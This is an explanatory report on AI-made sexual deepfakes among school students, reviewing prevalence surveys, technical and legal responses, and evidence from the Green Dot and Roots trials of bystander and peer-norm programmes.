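# Can peer norms and bystander reporting limit AI-made sexual abuse and harassment among students?

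## How AI-made sexual images spread among students, and what norm programmes try to change

An AI-made sexual image, also called a sexual deepfake, is a sexual picture or video of a real person made with generative AI without that person's consent. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of images, text or sound and uses them to create new material. Among school students, the usual case is a fake nude of a classmate. The maker puts an ordinary photo of the clothed classmate through a nudify tool, which is an app, website or AI model that replaces the clothes with an invented naked body.

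Governments have responded to AI-made sexual images mainly with criminal penalties and removal duties, and technology companies with filters. Another approach tries to influence the students around the maker and the target. Bystander programmes train students who see or learn of abuse, but are neither committing it nor its target, to notice it, step in safely, support the target or get help. Norm programmes, which often overlap with them, try to change what students believe their peers do and think. Schools used both against bullying, dating violence and sexual harassment long before nudify tools existed, and researchers have tested them in large trials. It is unclear whether those results transfer to AI-made images, because a programme that works on one kind of abuse or technology may not work on another.

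### The stages of an incident

An incident usually begins with an ordinary photo. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian explain in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) that a yearbook portrait or a social media post is enough to make a fake in minutes. Unlike when real nudes are leaked, the target need not have taken or sent anything intimate, so potential targets can do little to protect themselves except stay out of pictures. The US nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 teenagers for *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Of the 882 who worried about appearing in a sexual deepfake, 14% had stopped posting pictures or videos of themselves altogether.

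For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child-protection nonprofit Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 and found 24 who admitted making a deepfake nude of another person. Their reasons included curiosity, arousal and revenge for bullying. One 18-year-old wrote, "Because I was dared to." This group is too small to show how common each motive is, but a dare requires a second person, so in some incidents a bystander is involved before the image exists.

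Most of these makers shared what they had made. About 30% showed it to people at their school and 26% to the person in it. Another 27% said they had never shared it with anyone, which leaves classmates nothing to notice. Adults rarely see the sharing that does happen. Common Sense Media asked 341 teens who had shared sexual content made with AI, or knew someone who had, how it spread among the teens they knew. The most common answer was disappearing social media stories (55%), then private group chats (48%) and one-to-one messages (45%), while 37% mentioned conversations in person at school. Not all of that content showed classmates, but students use the same channels for their other communication.

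The next step is forwarding, which the surveys do not count separately for AI-made images of classmates. The nearest figures concern nudes in general. In Thorn's late-2025 survey of 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 (*Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025*, 2026), about one in six had seen or received someone else's nudes without that person's consent, and 3% admitted passing such images on. Although some surely did not admit it, it seems that most students who receive such an image do not forward it.

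Even a modest reduction in how often that minority forwards images can more than halve the audience. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a maker sends an image to five people, and each recipient has a 16% chance of forwarding it to five more. Each round reaches 0.8 times as many people as the one before, for an expected total of 25. If the chance of forwarding falls to 10%, the multiplier falls to 0.5 and the total to 10. This calculation applies only to person-to-person sharing. A single post to a year-group chat reaches everyone in it at once, so less forwarding afterwards would not reduce the audience within that group.

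The target may find out early, late or never. If a friend tells her on the first evening, she has a chance to act while few people have copies. The outcome then depends heavily on whether an adult finds out. Of the 82 people in Thorn's 2024 survey who knew that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, 34% told a parent or other trusted relative, 23% told their school and 21% went to the police. The most common response was blocking the person online, at 48%. By comparison, 62% of people who had never been through it thought they would tell a parent, and 53% thought they would tell the police.

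Bystanders also hesitate to tell adults. Among the 586 teens in the Common Sense Media survey who had seen AI-made sexual content of any kind, 48% said they could talk to close friends about disturbing material, 42% to parents, and only 13% to school counsellors or teachers. 19% would tell nobody. A 16-year-old boy said of adults, "You don't want to drag them into that mess." If teens usually tell friends first, whether an adult finds out depends a good deal on what those friends do.

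### How many students make, see or appear in these images

Five recent surveys give usable figures for American teenagers: the three above, an academic study (Steel 2026, *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*), and a yearly poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The poll's 2025 sample appears in *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools Connected to Negative Effects on Students*. The surveys' questions differed, and much of the disagreement between their results comes from the wording.

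| Survey and date | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, Nov–Dec 2025 | 657 teens aged 13–17 | "Has anyone ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you?" | 4% yes |
| | | "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" | 2% yes |
| | | Had they ever seen a deepfake nude of another child or teen? | 7% yes, 13% not sure |
| Common Sense Media, Nov–Dec 2025 | 1,314 teens aged 13–17 | Had they ever created, or shared, "AI-generated nudes or sexual content"? (fictional people count) | 8% created, 9% shared |
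| Center for Democracy and Technology, 2025 | 1,030 students in grades 9–12 | Had they heard of a sexual deepfake of someone linked to their school? | 12% yes |
| Thorn, Sept–Oct 2024 | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | The same two questions about being targeted and making | 6% targeted, 2% made one |
| Steel, Jan 2025 | 557 teens aged 13–17 | How often had they used nudify tools, on themselves or others, and had others done it to them? | 55% made an image, 54% received one, 36% targeted without consent |

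Thorn's late-2025 figures are the most useful of these here, because each question concerns a real person and a single role. In a school of 1,000 teenagers, they would mean about 40 targets, 20 makers and 70 students who had knowingly seen a fake nude of another young person. These numbers are rough, partly because 2% of 657 is only about 13 teens, so sampling error alone puts the share of makers anywhere from about 1% to 3%. The share of targets is probably too low, because students can't report images they don't know about.

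In the Common Sense Media survey, about 44% of teens had seen sexual content that they believed AI had made. This looks higher than Thorn's figure because it includes pictures of cartoon characters and celebrities as well as classmates. Of those teens, 11% had seen content showing themselves, which is roughly 5% of all teens surveyed and close to Thorn's result. Common Sense Media (2026) also announced that "almost a quarter" had seen such material of themselves or someone they knew, which has caused confusion because the figure covers only teens who had seen any of this content. The share of all teens surveyed is about one in ten.

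Steel's results are much higher than the others. His 55% mostly measures something other than abuse, since the most common activity was using a nudify tool on a picture of oneself. That cannot explain why 36% said someone had made an image of them without permission, which is nine times Thorn's rate. The sample might explain it, because parents could read the whole questionnaire first and only 967 of 9,098 agreed to let their child take part. But Thorn and Common Sense Media also recruited teens through parents on opt-in survey panels, so selection may not be the full explanation. Since three other measurements fall between 4% and 6%, it seems safest to treat 36% as an outlier until another study finds a similar rate.

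An older figure that still circulates widely comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), which found that 40% of 1,316 students knew of a deepfake of someone associated with their school in the 2023–24 school year. That figure covers every kind of deepfake, including joke videos. For sexual deepfakes alone, it was 15%, according to an interview with the group's Elizabeth Laird in Marketplace's *Illicit sexually explicit deepfakes are becoming a problem in schools* (2024). The 12% found a year later is not good evidence of a decline, because the gap is not much wider than sampling error. Both percentages also measure what students have heard about, and a whole school can know about a single incident.

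The evidence on who is targeted is less clear than most accounts suggest. Ding and colleagues describe the abuse as falling disproportionately on women and girls, and in Thorn's small 2024 group of makers, 74% had made images of females. Yet in Thorn's 2025 survey, 5% of boys and 2% of girls reported being targeted, though a handful of answers could account for the difference. Figures from outside the United States are scarcer. Steel cites a 2024 finding by the British regulator Ofcom that 14% of under-16s had come across a sexualised AI-made image or video in the past year, but that figure does not measure whether classmates were involved.

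### What technical controls can stop

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes safeguards that developers can build into a model, starting with its training data. If a company filters out sexual images of children, the model has no direct examples to learn from. But a model trained on both harmless pictures of children and adult pornography may still be able to combine the two, so developers also need guardrails to prevent this. Not all developers take these steps.

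Such safeguards work best when a company runs the model on its own computers, where every request passes through its filters. But many image models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download. After that, Ó Ciardha and colleagues write, there is "no central authority capable of restricting its use". People can remove the safety features and share the altered copy, and improvements to later releases don't affect copies already downloaded. Carefully selecting training data makes a model harder to alter, but many older models were trained without such selection and are still in circulation.

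Removing nudify apps from app stores affects students more directly. Common Sense Media calls for the stores to refuse all such apps. This would at least reach casual users, since 70% of the 24 people in Thorn's sample who had made such images got their software from app stores. The extra obstacle may stop a student acting on a dare or a moment of curiosity, but it will not stop a determined one. Ding and colleagues compare current efforts to whack-a-mole, because a new app or model soon replaces each one removed.

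The remaining technical idea is to protect the photo. Before posting a picture, its owner adds invisible changes that should make later AI edits fail. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026), in *BODYBENCH*, tested four recent methods against nudification and found that they mostly failed. The only success required the defender to know in advance exactly how the attacker would edit the picture. Students also have no chance to protect photos of themselves that friends, teams and schools post.

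### What the law requires, and when it acts

The main US federal measure is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a real person without their consent, including AI-made images. It also requires social media companies to remove such an image within 48 hours of a verified request (Education Week, 2026). The Act applies when an image shows certain parts of the body and the person in it is identifiable.

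When the person depicted is under 18, an older federal law applies. Steel notes that it bans producing, viewing or distributing pornographic AI-made images of minors, even if no real child appears in them. On paper, then, many teenagers who make these images have committed a serious federal crime before they share anything, though prosecutors can leave such cases to education or school discipline. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that several criminalise creation without clearly defining who counts as the creator.

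Britain also punishes both making and sharing these images. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as later amended, covers "pseudo-photographs" of children, a term broad enough to include AI fakes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to make an intimate fake of an adult or ask someone else to make one. Australia has focused more on removal. Its Online Safety Act 2021 lets a national regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, order a service to take down an intimate image, including an altered one, normally within 24 hours.

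A ban on making these images can deter students if they know about it and expect to be caught. Otherwise, these laws help only after an image exists and someone who knows about it reports it. The 48-hour removal deadline is short for a company, but an image can spread through a group chat much faster, and removing a post does not delete the copies students have already saved. Education Week quotes Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, who wants school rules to go beyond threats of punishment and tell students, "Here is who you report something like this to."

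### What bystander and norm programmes try to change

Most bystander programmes rest on a model that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley set out in *The Unresponsive Bystander* in 1970. A person who helps has to get through five steps, and can stop at any of them. For an AI-made sexual image they look like this:

1. Notice the event. The student sees the image or hears that it exists.
2. Interpret it as abuse. This is harder than with a real leaked nude, because a fake is easy to wave off as a joke.
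3. Take responsibility. In a chat with thirty members, each can suppose that someone else has already told a teacher.
4. Know how to help. The student could refuse to forward the image, tell the target, or go to an adult. Some well-meant responses do damage: a student who sends the picture to a friend as proof has distributed it again.
5. Act, in spite of the risk of becoming the next target or getting a name as an informer.

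If 80% of students got through each of the five steps, and the steps were independent, only about a third would get through all five. This is a reason to be wary of programmes that teach one step well, such as recognising abuse, but neglect the others.

The evidence behind the model came from staged emergencies. In one experiment, Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear. In another experiment, smoke seeped into a waiting room. Three-quarters of people sitting alone reported it, but only one in ten did when the two strangers beside them, who were working for the experimenters, ignored it. The intercom result concerns the third step, responsibility, while the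 smoke result concerns the second, since people looked at calm faces and decided nothing was wrong.

Norm programmes start from that last finding. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people believe others in their group do, from injunctive norms, which are what they believe others approve or disapprove of. Either belief can be wrong, even when the other is right. For example, a boy may correctly think that few of his friends have ever made a fake nude, but wrongly think that they would find one funny.

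A whole group can make the second mistake together. In a chat with twelve members, for example, two might post laughing replies to a fake nude of a classmate while the other ten are disgusted but say nothing because speaking up feels risky. Each of the ten knows why she is quiet but not why the others are, so she takes the nine other silences and two laughs to mean that eleven people do not mind. She stays quiet too, which gives the others the same impression. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The ten already think the image is wrong, but they do not know that most of the chat agrees with them.

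In norm correction, a school surveys its students anonymously and then tells them the result, for example that most of them disapprove of harassment. Other programmes try to make disapproval visible through opinion leaders, students whom others respect or copy, in the hope that the rest will follow. Both approaches require disapproval to be widespread already. In a team or friendship group where most members actually find AI-made sexual images funny, an honest report of their views would make matters worse.

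There is little direct evidence that students misjudge one another about AI-made images. In a 2023 Thorn survey, 11% of minors thought their friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, while 2% admitted doing so themselves in the later surveys. The first figure is the share who suspect at least one person they know, and the second is the share who say they have made such images, so the gap doesn't show that students exaggerate the problem. If 2% of students are makers, a class of 30 has about a 45% chance of containing at least one, so the 11% may well be too low. A proper test would ask students to estimate how many in their year have made such an image and how many would disapprove, then compare the answers with an anonymous count.

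Because of descriptive norms, attempts to raise the alarm can also backfire. A poster with the claim that 55% of teenagers have used a nudify tool would make the behaviour look normal to students, and that figure comes from the least typical survey available. The 2% figure is better supported and makes a better message.

### How trials measure the result

Trials of these programmes usually measure perpetration (doing the abuse) separately from victimisation (suffering it), mostly through anonymous surveys. After a programme, answers can change even if behaviour has not. Some students may hide what they did because they now feel ashamed of it, and others may report things they used to regard as harmless.

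The standard design is the cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole schools or teams to the programme or to a comparison group. Assigning individual students would make little sense, since they talk to each other and a norm belongs to a group. But students at the same school resemble one another, so each extra student adds less information than an independently sampled one would. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per school and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between schools. With 100 students per school and a ρ of 0.02, the divisor is 2.98, so a trial of 6,000 students provides about as much information as 2,000 independent students would.

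Suppose that in such a trial 10% of students in the comparison schools report harassing someone during the year, and 8% in the programme schools do. The rate ratio is 8% divided by 10%, or 0.80, so the rate is 20% lower in the programme schools. That means 20 fewer students per 1,000 report harassing someone. The same trial might also score students' willingness to step in on a five-point scale, with an average of 3.2 in the programme schools and 3.0 in the others. If the standard deviation, or spread, of individual scores is 1.0, the standardised mean difference is 0.2 divided by 1.0, or 0.20. The average student in the programme schools would then score higher than about 58% of students in the comparison schools. Researchers can use this measure to compare trials that used different questionnaires, but it often describes attitudes or intentions, which can improve without any fall in abuse.

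A rate ratio does not show how common the behaviour was to begin with. If 2% of students make sexual images with AI, as in Thorn's surveys, a ratio of 0.80 lowers the figure to 1.6%, which is 4 fewer makers per 1,000 students. That reduction could be worthwhile because each maker may have had several targets, but it would be hard to prove. A trial needs about 3,200 independent students in each group to distinguish 8% from 10%, and more than 17,000 to distinguish 1.6% from 2%, before any correction for clustering. These sample sizes assume the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

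## Green Dot in 26 Kentucky high schools

Green Dot is a bystander programme that Dorothy Edwards developed at the University of Kentucky in 2006, at first for college students. Researchers at the university later tested a high school version with funding from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence* (Coker, Bush and colleagues, 2017), the main report on that trial, found no clear benefit for the first two years, but after that fewer students in the programme schools reported committing sexual violence. The trial ended in 2014 and did not study AI. It is relevant here because the researchers measured abuse as well as attitudes and followed whole schools for four years.

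### The programme

Educators from local rape crisis centres delivered Green Dot in two parts. Each year they gave a 50-minute speech to the school. They used "red dot" for an act of violence or a warning sign of one, and "green dot" for anything a student does to make violence less likely. They also talked about their own experience of stepping in and what stops people from doing so.

The second part was a five-hour training for a smaller number of students, in groups that averaged 32. It covered sexual violence, harassment, stalking and dating violence, and it offered three ways to act:

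- Direct: confront the person or the situation.
- Distract: interrupt what is happening, or draw someone away from it.
- Delegate: find a person better placed to deal with it, such as a teacher, a parent, another friend or the police.

The fourth step of the bystander model is knowing how to help. The training taught students several ways to do this, so a shy student who would never confront a classmate could still distract the people involved or delegate to someone else.

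The educators aimed the training at students who were opinion leaders. The method came from HIV prevention, where health workers had recruited popular people to spread safer habits among their friends (Cook-Craig, Coker and colleagues, 2014, *Challenge and Opportunity in Evaluating a Diffusion-Based Active Bystanding Prevention Program*). School staff helped to identify the opinion leaders, who were not necessarily the best pupils or the sports captains. The educators aimed to train 12% to 15% of the students in each school, on the theory that new behaviour spreads by itself once that many influential people have taken it up.

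The trial cannot show whether that theory is right. Spare training places went to other students, and Coker, Bush and colleagues (2018), in *Bystander Program Effectiveness to Reduce Violence Acceptance*, acknowledge that they do not know what proportion of the trainees were opinion leaders. No school trained a random 13% of its students for comparison, either. The Roots trial in New Jersey, described in the next section, is a better test of whether the choice of students matters.

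The share of students who had taken the five-hour training rose from 8.3% in Year 1 to 12.6% in Year 3 and 13.2% in Year 4, or 2,599 students in all. The speech reached fewer people than the plan implies: 58% of students in the programme schools recalled hearing one in Year 1, and 47% did in Year 4.

### How the researchers tested it

Each of Kentucky's 13 regional rape crisis centres chose two similar schools from a list of 36 that were willing to take part. The researchers randomly assigned one school in each pair to Green Dot and the other to a waiting list. The 13 comparison schools agreed to run no other bystander programme until the trial ended.

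Every spring from 2010 to 2014, research staff invited all students in grades 9 to 12 to fill in an anonymous paper questionnaire about the previous 12 months. The 2010 survey took place before the programme started and showed no significant differences between the two groups. Students completed 89,707 questionnaires in total. The researchers discarded 9,427 with missing answers and another 6,485 with contradictory answers, such as reporting symptoms of alcohol abuse but never having drunk alcohol. The remaining 73,795 responses came from a smaller number of students, because one student could respond in up to four different years. The researchers could not link a student's responses across years because the questionnaires were anonymous.

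The main outcome was sexual violence perpetration. Students counted as perpetrators if they admitted pressuring someone into sex, physically forcing someone into sex, or having sex with someone who was unable to consent because of alcohol or drugs.

### Results by year

The table shows the share of students who admitted sexual violence and the average number of events per school. The range after each rate ratio is its 95% confidence interval, the values reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes 1.00, the difference is not statistically significant.

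| Year | Comparison schools | Programme schools | Rate ratio | Events per school (comparison / programme) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 7.26% | 7.00% | 0.96 (0.85–1.09) | not given |
| Year 1 | 6.61% | 7.40% | 1.12 (0.96–1.30) | 211 / 300 |
| Year 2 | 7.67% | 7.22% | 0.94 (0.81–1.10) | 269 / 292 |
| Year 3 | 6.33% | 5.28% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) | 281 / 161 |
| Year 4 | 6.28% | 4.97% | 0.79 (0.67–0.94) | 245 / 157 |

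In Year 4, the difference was 1.31 percentage points, or about 13 fewer perpetrators per 1,000 students, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 21. Fewer students also reported being victims of sexual violence, at 13.4% against 15.4% in Year 3 and 13.2% against 14.9% in Year 4.

The researchers had expected a delay, because trained students would have to change first and then influence their friends. The effect appeared only when the share of trained students reached the 12% to 15% target, which fits that explanation. A school that evaluated Green Dot after one year would probably have dropped it.

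Sexual harassment and stalking are closer to image abuse than forced sex is. The harassment questions covered sexual jokes or stories that made another student uneasy, rude remarks and gestures, and repeatedly asking for a date after a refusal. One of the three stalking questions covered unwanted gifts, calls, messages, or pictures posted on social networks, but only if the student had done this to someone they were, or had been, interested in dating. Passing round a picture of a classmate as a joke would not have counted, and none of the questions covered making or forwarding sexual images.

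| Acts that students admitted, per school | Comparison | Programme | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment, Year 3 | 515 | 338 | −178 (−324 to −31) |
| Sexual harassment, Year 4 | 488 | 375 | −113 (−226 to 1) |
| Stalking, Year 3 | 330 | 199 | −131 (−220 to −42) |
| Stalking, Year 4 | 289 | 225 | −65 (−143 to 14) |

Both differences were significant in Year 3, but neither was in Year 4. The US Justice Department's review service, CrimeSolutions, considered only the Year 4 survey, so it correctly recorded no significant effect on harassment. This doesn't show that the programme had no effect. In Year 4, students in the programme schools still reported committing 23% fewer acts of harassment and 22% fewer of stalking, and the interval for harassment only just includes zero. The effect may have shrunk after Year 3, when the gaps were 34% and 40%, but the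 data are too imprecise to show whether it had disappeared.

### Why events fell further than the number of perpetrators

In Year 3, programme schools had 43% fewer acts of sexual violence than comparison schools (161 against 281) but only 17% fewer perpetrators. The percentages differ because the researchers counted acts by adding up students' answers to the three questions across each school. Students answered each question by ticking a range, which the researchers scored at its lowest value (0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times), so one student could contribute up to 30 acts.

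A few frequent offenders can therefore dominate a school's total. In an invented example, 50 students each report one act and another 10 report twenty each, for a total of 250. If five of those ten stop, the number of perpetrators falls by 8% and the number of events by 40%. Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky. With about 570 usable questionnaires per school each year, the Year 3 figures work out at roughly eight events per perpetrator in the comparison schools and five in the programme schools.

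Frequent offenders may have cut back, which would be valuable, but joke answers can also distort the total, since a student who ticks the highest box three times adds as much as 30 students who each admit a single act. The findings did not change when the researchers put the contradictory questionnaires back in, which is reassuring, but the check for contradictions would have missed joke answers that were consistent. The share of students who offended is less sensitive to a few extreme answers, so 13 fewer perpetrators per 1,000 is a safer summary than the "120 fewer events" per school that the researchers emphasised.

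### How far to trust the result

Some Year 1 results were worse in the programme schools. They had 89 more acts of sexual violence per school than the comparison schools (confidence interval 7 to 172). Physical dating violence was also higher, at 159 acts against 105, and among boys the rate ratio for sexual violence was 1.22. Bush, Coker and colleagues (2019), in *Do Violence Acceptance and Bystander Actions Explain the Effects of Green Dot*, say that an early rise was "not unexpected", since the speeches taught students to recognise violence. Students may have reported acts that they would previously have overlooked. The speeches are unlikely to have caused much extra violence by then, because they began in autumn 2010 and the survey the following spring covered the previous 12 months, part of which came before the programme. The differences may also be due to chance.

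The bad first year also makes the trial's most impressive statistic look stronger. The main test was for a change over time in the gap between the two groups, and its p-value was 0.0003, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so large a change. But the change was larger because the Green Dot schools started out worse than the comparison schools. The separate results for Years 3 and 4 are a better guide, and they are less decisive. The upper ends of the intervals for the rate ratios are 0.99 and 0.94, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

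The effect on perpetration was significant for girls in both years but not for boys in either. In Year 4, the rate ratio was 0.73 for girls and 0.83 for boys (interval for boys 0.66 to 1.05). These estimates are too close to show that the programme works better for girls. Still, a school mainly concerned about boys' behaviour cannot rely on this trial as proof that the programme reduces perpetration by boys.

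Participation is a more serious problem. The response rate fell from 92.6% of the students present in 2010 to 76.6% in 2014. At the Year 4 rates, a school with 1,000 students present would have about 766 respondents, including 48 admitted perpetrators if it was a comparison school and 38 if it was a programme school. Ten more perpetrators declining the survey in the programme school would account for the whole difference. There is no sign that this happened, and response rates over the full trial were almost equal (84.4% in programme schools and 83.4% in comparison schools). But similar rates do not prove that the same kinds of student refused in both groups.

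All the outcomes were self-reported, and students knew whether their school had the programme, so some may have been too ashamed to admit what they had done. But that shame gives them no reason to hide that someone harmed them, and training in how to recognise abuse should make them report more of it. The share of students who reported suffering sexual violence was nonetheless 13% lower in Year 3 and 12% lower in Year 4. Dishonest answers are therefore less likely to explain the whole result, though the Year 4 interval for victimisation reaches 1.00.

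Edwards, the developer, also adapted the curriculum for the trial, trained the educators for four days and, with the research staff, reviewed recordings of their sessions. Educators who strayed from the curriculum received extra training or lost the job. This supervision probably made the delivery better than in ordinary use, though it would not bias students' answers. Even so, ten of the 28 educators taught for only one of the four years. KASAP's *Green Dot*, a current description by the association of Kentucky's sexual assault programmes, outlines much the same package, with a 45-minute speech and five hours of training for 15% of students. Schools that adopt it without similar supervision may get weaker results.

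Two outside reviews have been cautious. CrimeSolutions rates Green Dot "Promising". In Foundations' *Green Dot* (2025), a British appraisal, the reviewers gave it a preliminary rating of 2+ and wrote that "we cannot be confident that the programme caused the improvement", because it was unclear who dropped out and how similar the two groups were at the start. The concern about dropouts is fair, but the one about similarity seems too harsh, because the groups' baseline rates of sexual violence were 7.00% and 7.26%. The trial gives reasonable evidence that Green Dot modestly reduced sexual violence, but a second trial is needed to settle the matter.

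### Whether changed attitudes or bystander actions explain the effect

Green Dot is meant to work by making students less tolerant of violence and more likely to step in. Bush and colleagues tested this by adding each factor to their statistical model. If a programme reduces violence only by changing attitudes, its effect should disappear once the model accounts for attitudes.

In Year 3, the unadjusted difference was 121 fewer acts of sexual violence per school. It shrank to 72 after adjustment for attitudes, to 68 after adjustment for bystander actions, and to 22 after adjustment for both. Bush and colleagues concluded that attitudes mattered more, since the effect over all four years missed their 1% significance threshold after adjustment for attitudes (p = 0.02) but met it after adjustment for bystander actions (p = 0.003). However, there is little reason to rank one above the other based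 on the Year 3 figures, because adjusting for either shrank the difference by a similar amount.

The explanation as a whole also has problems. Students who give the approved answer about attitudes may also give the approved answer about behaviour, so their answers on both would move together even if neither had really changed. The analysis covered only 26 schools, and some of its results are the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Once the programme was fully running, schools whose students were less accepting of violence had more sexual violence. The programme had raised the number of bystander actions early on, but by that stage the increase had disappeared. Bush and colleagues suggest that fewer incidents left fewer chances to step in. This is plausible, but the survey counted actions and not opportunities, so it can't rule out that students were no longer more likely than others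 to step in when they had the chance.

The change in attitudes was small. On a scale from 0 to 21, where a higher score means more acceptance of sexual violence, students in the programme schools averaged 4.95 in Year 4 and those in the other schools averaged 5.37, a standardised mean difference of about 0.12. Coker and colleagues report that attitudes did not differ in Years 1 and 2 and then diverged in Year 3, the same year as behaviour. Because the surveys were annual, they cannot show which changed first.

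These questions also measured students' own attitudes rather than what they thought their classmates believed. The researchers describe the attitude scores as social norms, but students rated how much they personally agreed with statements such as "Sometimes violence is the only way to express your feelings". A student could answer the same way every year while learning that most classmates agreed with her. The trial therefore gives some support to bystander training as a package, but little evidence about norm correction.

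The programme may have helped some students more than others. Mennicke, Bush and colleagues (2021), in *Bystander Intervention Efficacy to Reduce Teen Dating Violence Among High School Youth*, separately analysed the roughly 21% of respondents who had seen violence between their parents. In the final two years, these students committed less physical and psychological dating violence if they attended a programme school. Among the other students, the only significant improvement was in psychological victimisation. If this pattern is real, most of the benefit went to a minority at higher risk. But this is a secondary analysis of the same surveys, and it covers only dating violence.

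### After the students left school

The researchers also followed some students beyond high school, recruiting final-year students from 24 of the original 26 schools between 2013 and 2015 and surveying them again by email in spring 2018. *How Does Green Dot Bystander Training in High School and Beyond Impact* (Coker, Bush and colleagues, 2021) compares students from the programme schools with those from the other schools on five measures of sexism and acceptance of violence. Four showed no significant difference, but ambivalent sexism scores had fallen slightly more among students from the programme schools.

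The follow-up is too weak to show that the effect had worn off. Only 16.8% of those who took the first survey completed the last one, and 1,831 people remained in the analysis. Those who dropped out were more often male and had been more accepting of violence at the first survey. Half of the comparison group also reported Green Dot training after leaving school, usually because colleges had begun to offer it.

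The students who completed the study also showed little effect of the programme at recruitment, so there was little that could fade later. Coker had found that, among all 10,727 students at recruitment, those from the programme schools scored lower on two of the five measures. Among the 1,831 who completed the study, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the five, even at recruitment. The researchers compared only attitudes in this analysis, so it is unknown whether the drop in sexual violence lasted after the students left school.

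## Well-connected students as examples: the Roots trial in 56 New Jersey middle schools

School staff helped to pick Green Dot's opinion leaders, and the Kentucky trial could not show whether that choice made any difference. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow designed a trial to answer that question, testing a programme called Roots among 24,191 students in New Jersey middle schools (grades 5 to 8) in the 2012–13 school year. Their 2016 paper attracted press coverage for a 30% fall in conflict between students. They have since corrected that figure to 25%, and the fall is not statistically significant. The trial gives better evidence for the narrower claim that well-connected students can change what their friends believe the rest of the school thinks.

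### How the researchers chose the students

*Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2020), the public record of the trial's data, reports that more than 110 schools answered an invitation to take part, partly because a new state law required them to run anti-bullying programmes. The researchers selected 60 schools, four of which dropped out, and randomly assigned half of the remaining 56 to Roots and half to a comparison group.

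The researchers first mapped each school's social network. Every student received a list of everyone at the school and named up to ten people they had chosen to spend time with in the last few weeks, in school, outside it or online. The researchers called the 10% of students named by the most schoolmates "social referents". They asked about time spent together rather than popularity because they wanted to find the students whose behaviour others saw most.

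Adults might have chosen different students. In Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016), Paluck said that adults usually pick the "good" kids, but some referents were "right smack in the center of student conflicts". Others played in the school band or belonged to the maths club.

In each programme school, an algorithm then selected an eligible group of about 15% of the students, balanced by grade and gender and capped at 64. The researchers invited a random half to join the programme. The groups averaged 26 members and totalled 728, about 6% of students in the programme schools. The random draw also affected how many referents each group contained. Their share ranged from 0 to 37%, according to Taylor, Hardman and Riordan (2024) in *Grassroots Efficacy Trial*, the plan for a British version of the programme.

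### What the groups did

A trained research assistant met each group every two weeks. The assistant asked what made people unhappy or uncomfortable at school, rather than teaching a lesson on bullying, and the students' answers differed from school to school. *Bullying at school can be reduced by half by influential students* (O'Sullivan, 2016), which is based on Paluck's own account, gives examples such as "gay" used as an insult and cafeteria tables where only certain people were welcome. Once students in a group trusted each other, girls also talked about harassment over their relationships with boys.

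The students turned these complaints into hashtag slogans for paper and online posters, with their own photos beside them. During the year they also gave more than 2,500 orange wristbands to people they saw being friendly or calming a conflict. *The Roots curriculum* (Spence-Ash, Domlyn and colleagues, 2013) sets out the whole programme in ten meetings.

Unlike a norm-correction message, a Roots poster showed only that one particular student disapproved of something. Paluck wanted the students to choose the words themselves because classmates would learn little about those students' real opinions from an adult's slogan.

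### The fall in recorded conflict

The researchers measured conflict using the schools' disciplinary records, which 49 of the 56 schools supplied. CNN's *The key to stop bullying* (2016) quotes the paper's estimate that Roots reduced incidents from 2,695 to 2,012 among the 11,938 students in the programme schools. The first number is an estimate of what would have happened in the same year without Roots, though some accounts present the change as a fall over time. The difference is 57 incidents per 1,000 students, or 25%.

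*Correction* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2018) explains that the paper's 30% came from dividing a rounded effect of 0.06 incidents per student by a rounded average of 0.20 in the comparison schools. The researchers had adjusted the effect, but not the average, for background differences. With both adjusted the fall is 25%, and with neither adjusted it is 23%. The correction also repeats that the overall effect is not significant at the 5% level, so the data are compatible with no change. The 30% figure still circulates, including on the page where schools download the curriculum.

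Groups with more referents seem to have reduced conflict more. O'Sullivan reports that schools where referents made up at least 20% of the group had 60% less conflict than the comparison schools. This is the trial's main evidence that it matters who delivers the message, and the random draw makes it more credible than a comparison of schools that had chosen their own leaders. But it rests on 28 programme schools at most, and it is hard to reconcile with the overall result. The average group had about five referents among 26 members, or 19%, so 20% was close to average. If half the schools reached that share and had 60% less conflict, the other half would need about 10% more conflict than the comparison schools to produce an overall fall of 25%. Either groups with few referents slightly increased conflict, or the 60% figure is too high. The second seems more likely, since estimates from so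 few schools are imprecise.

### Tracing influence from one student to another

Friends tend to resemble each other, so a trained student's friends may have behaved well before the training. Ordinary surveys therefore can't separate influence from similarity. The random draw within each school solves much of this problem. When two students each have one eligible friend and only one of those friends is drawn for training, chance alone decides which student has a trained friend. If many such pairs differ at the end of the year, the trained friends probably caused the difference.

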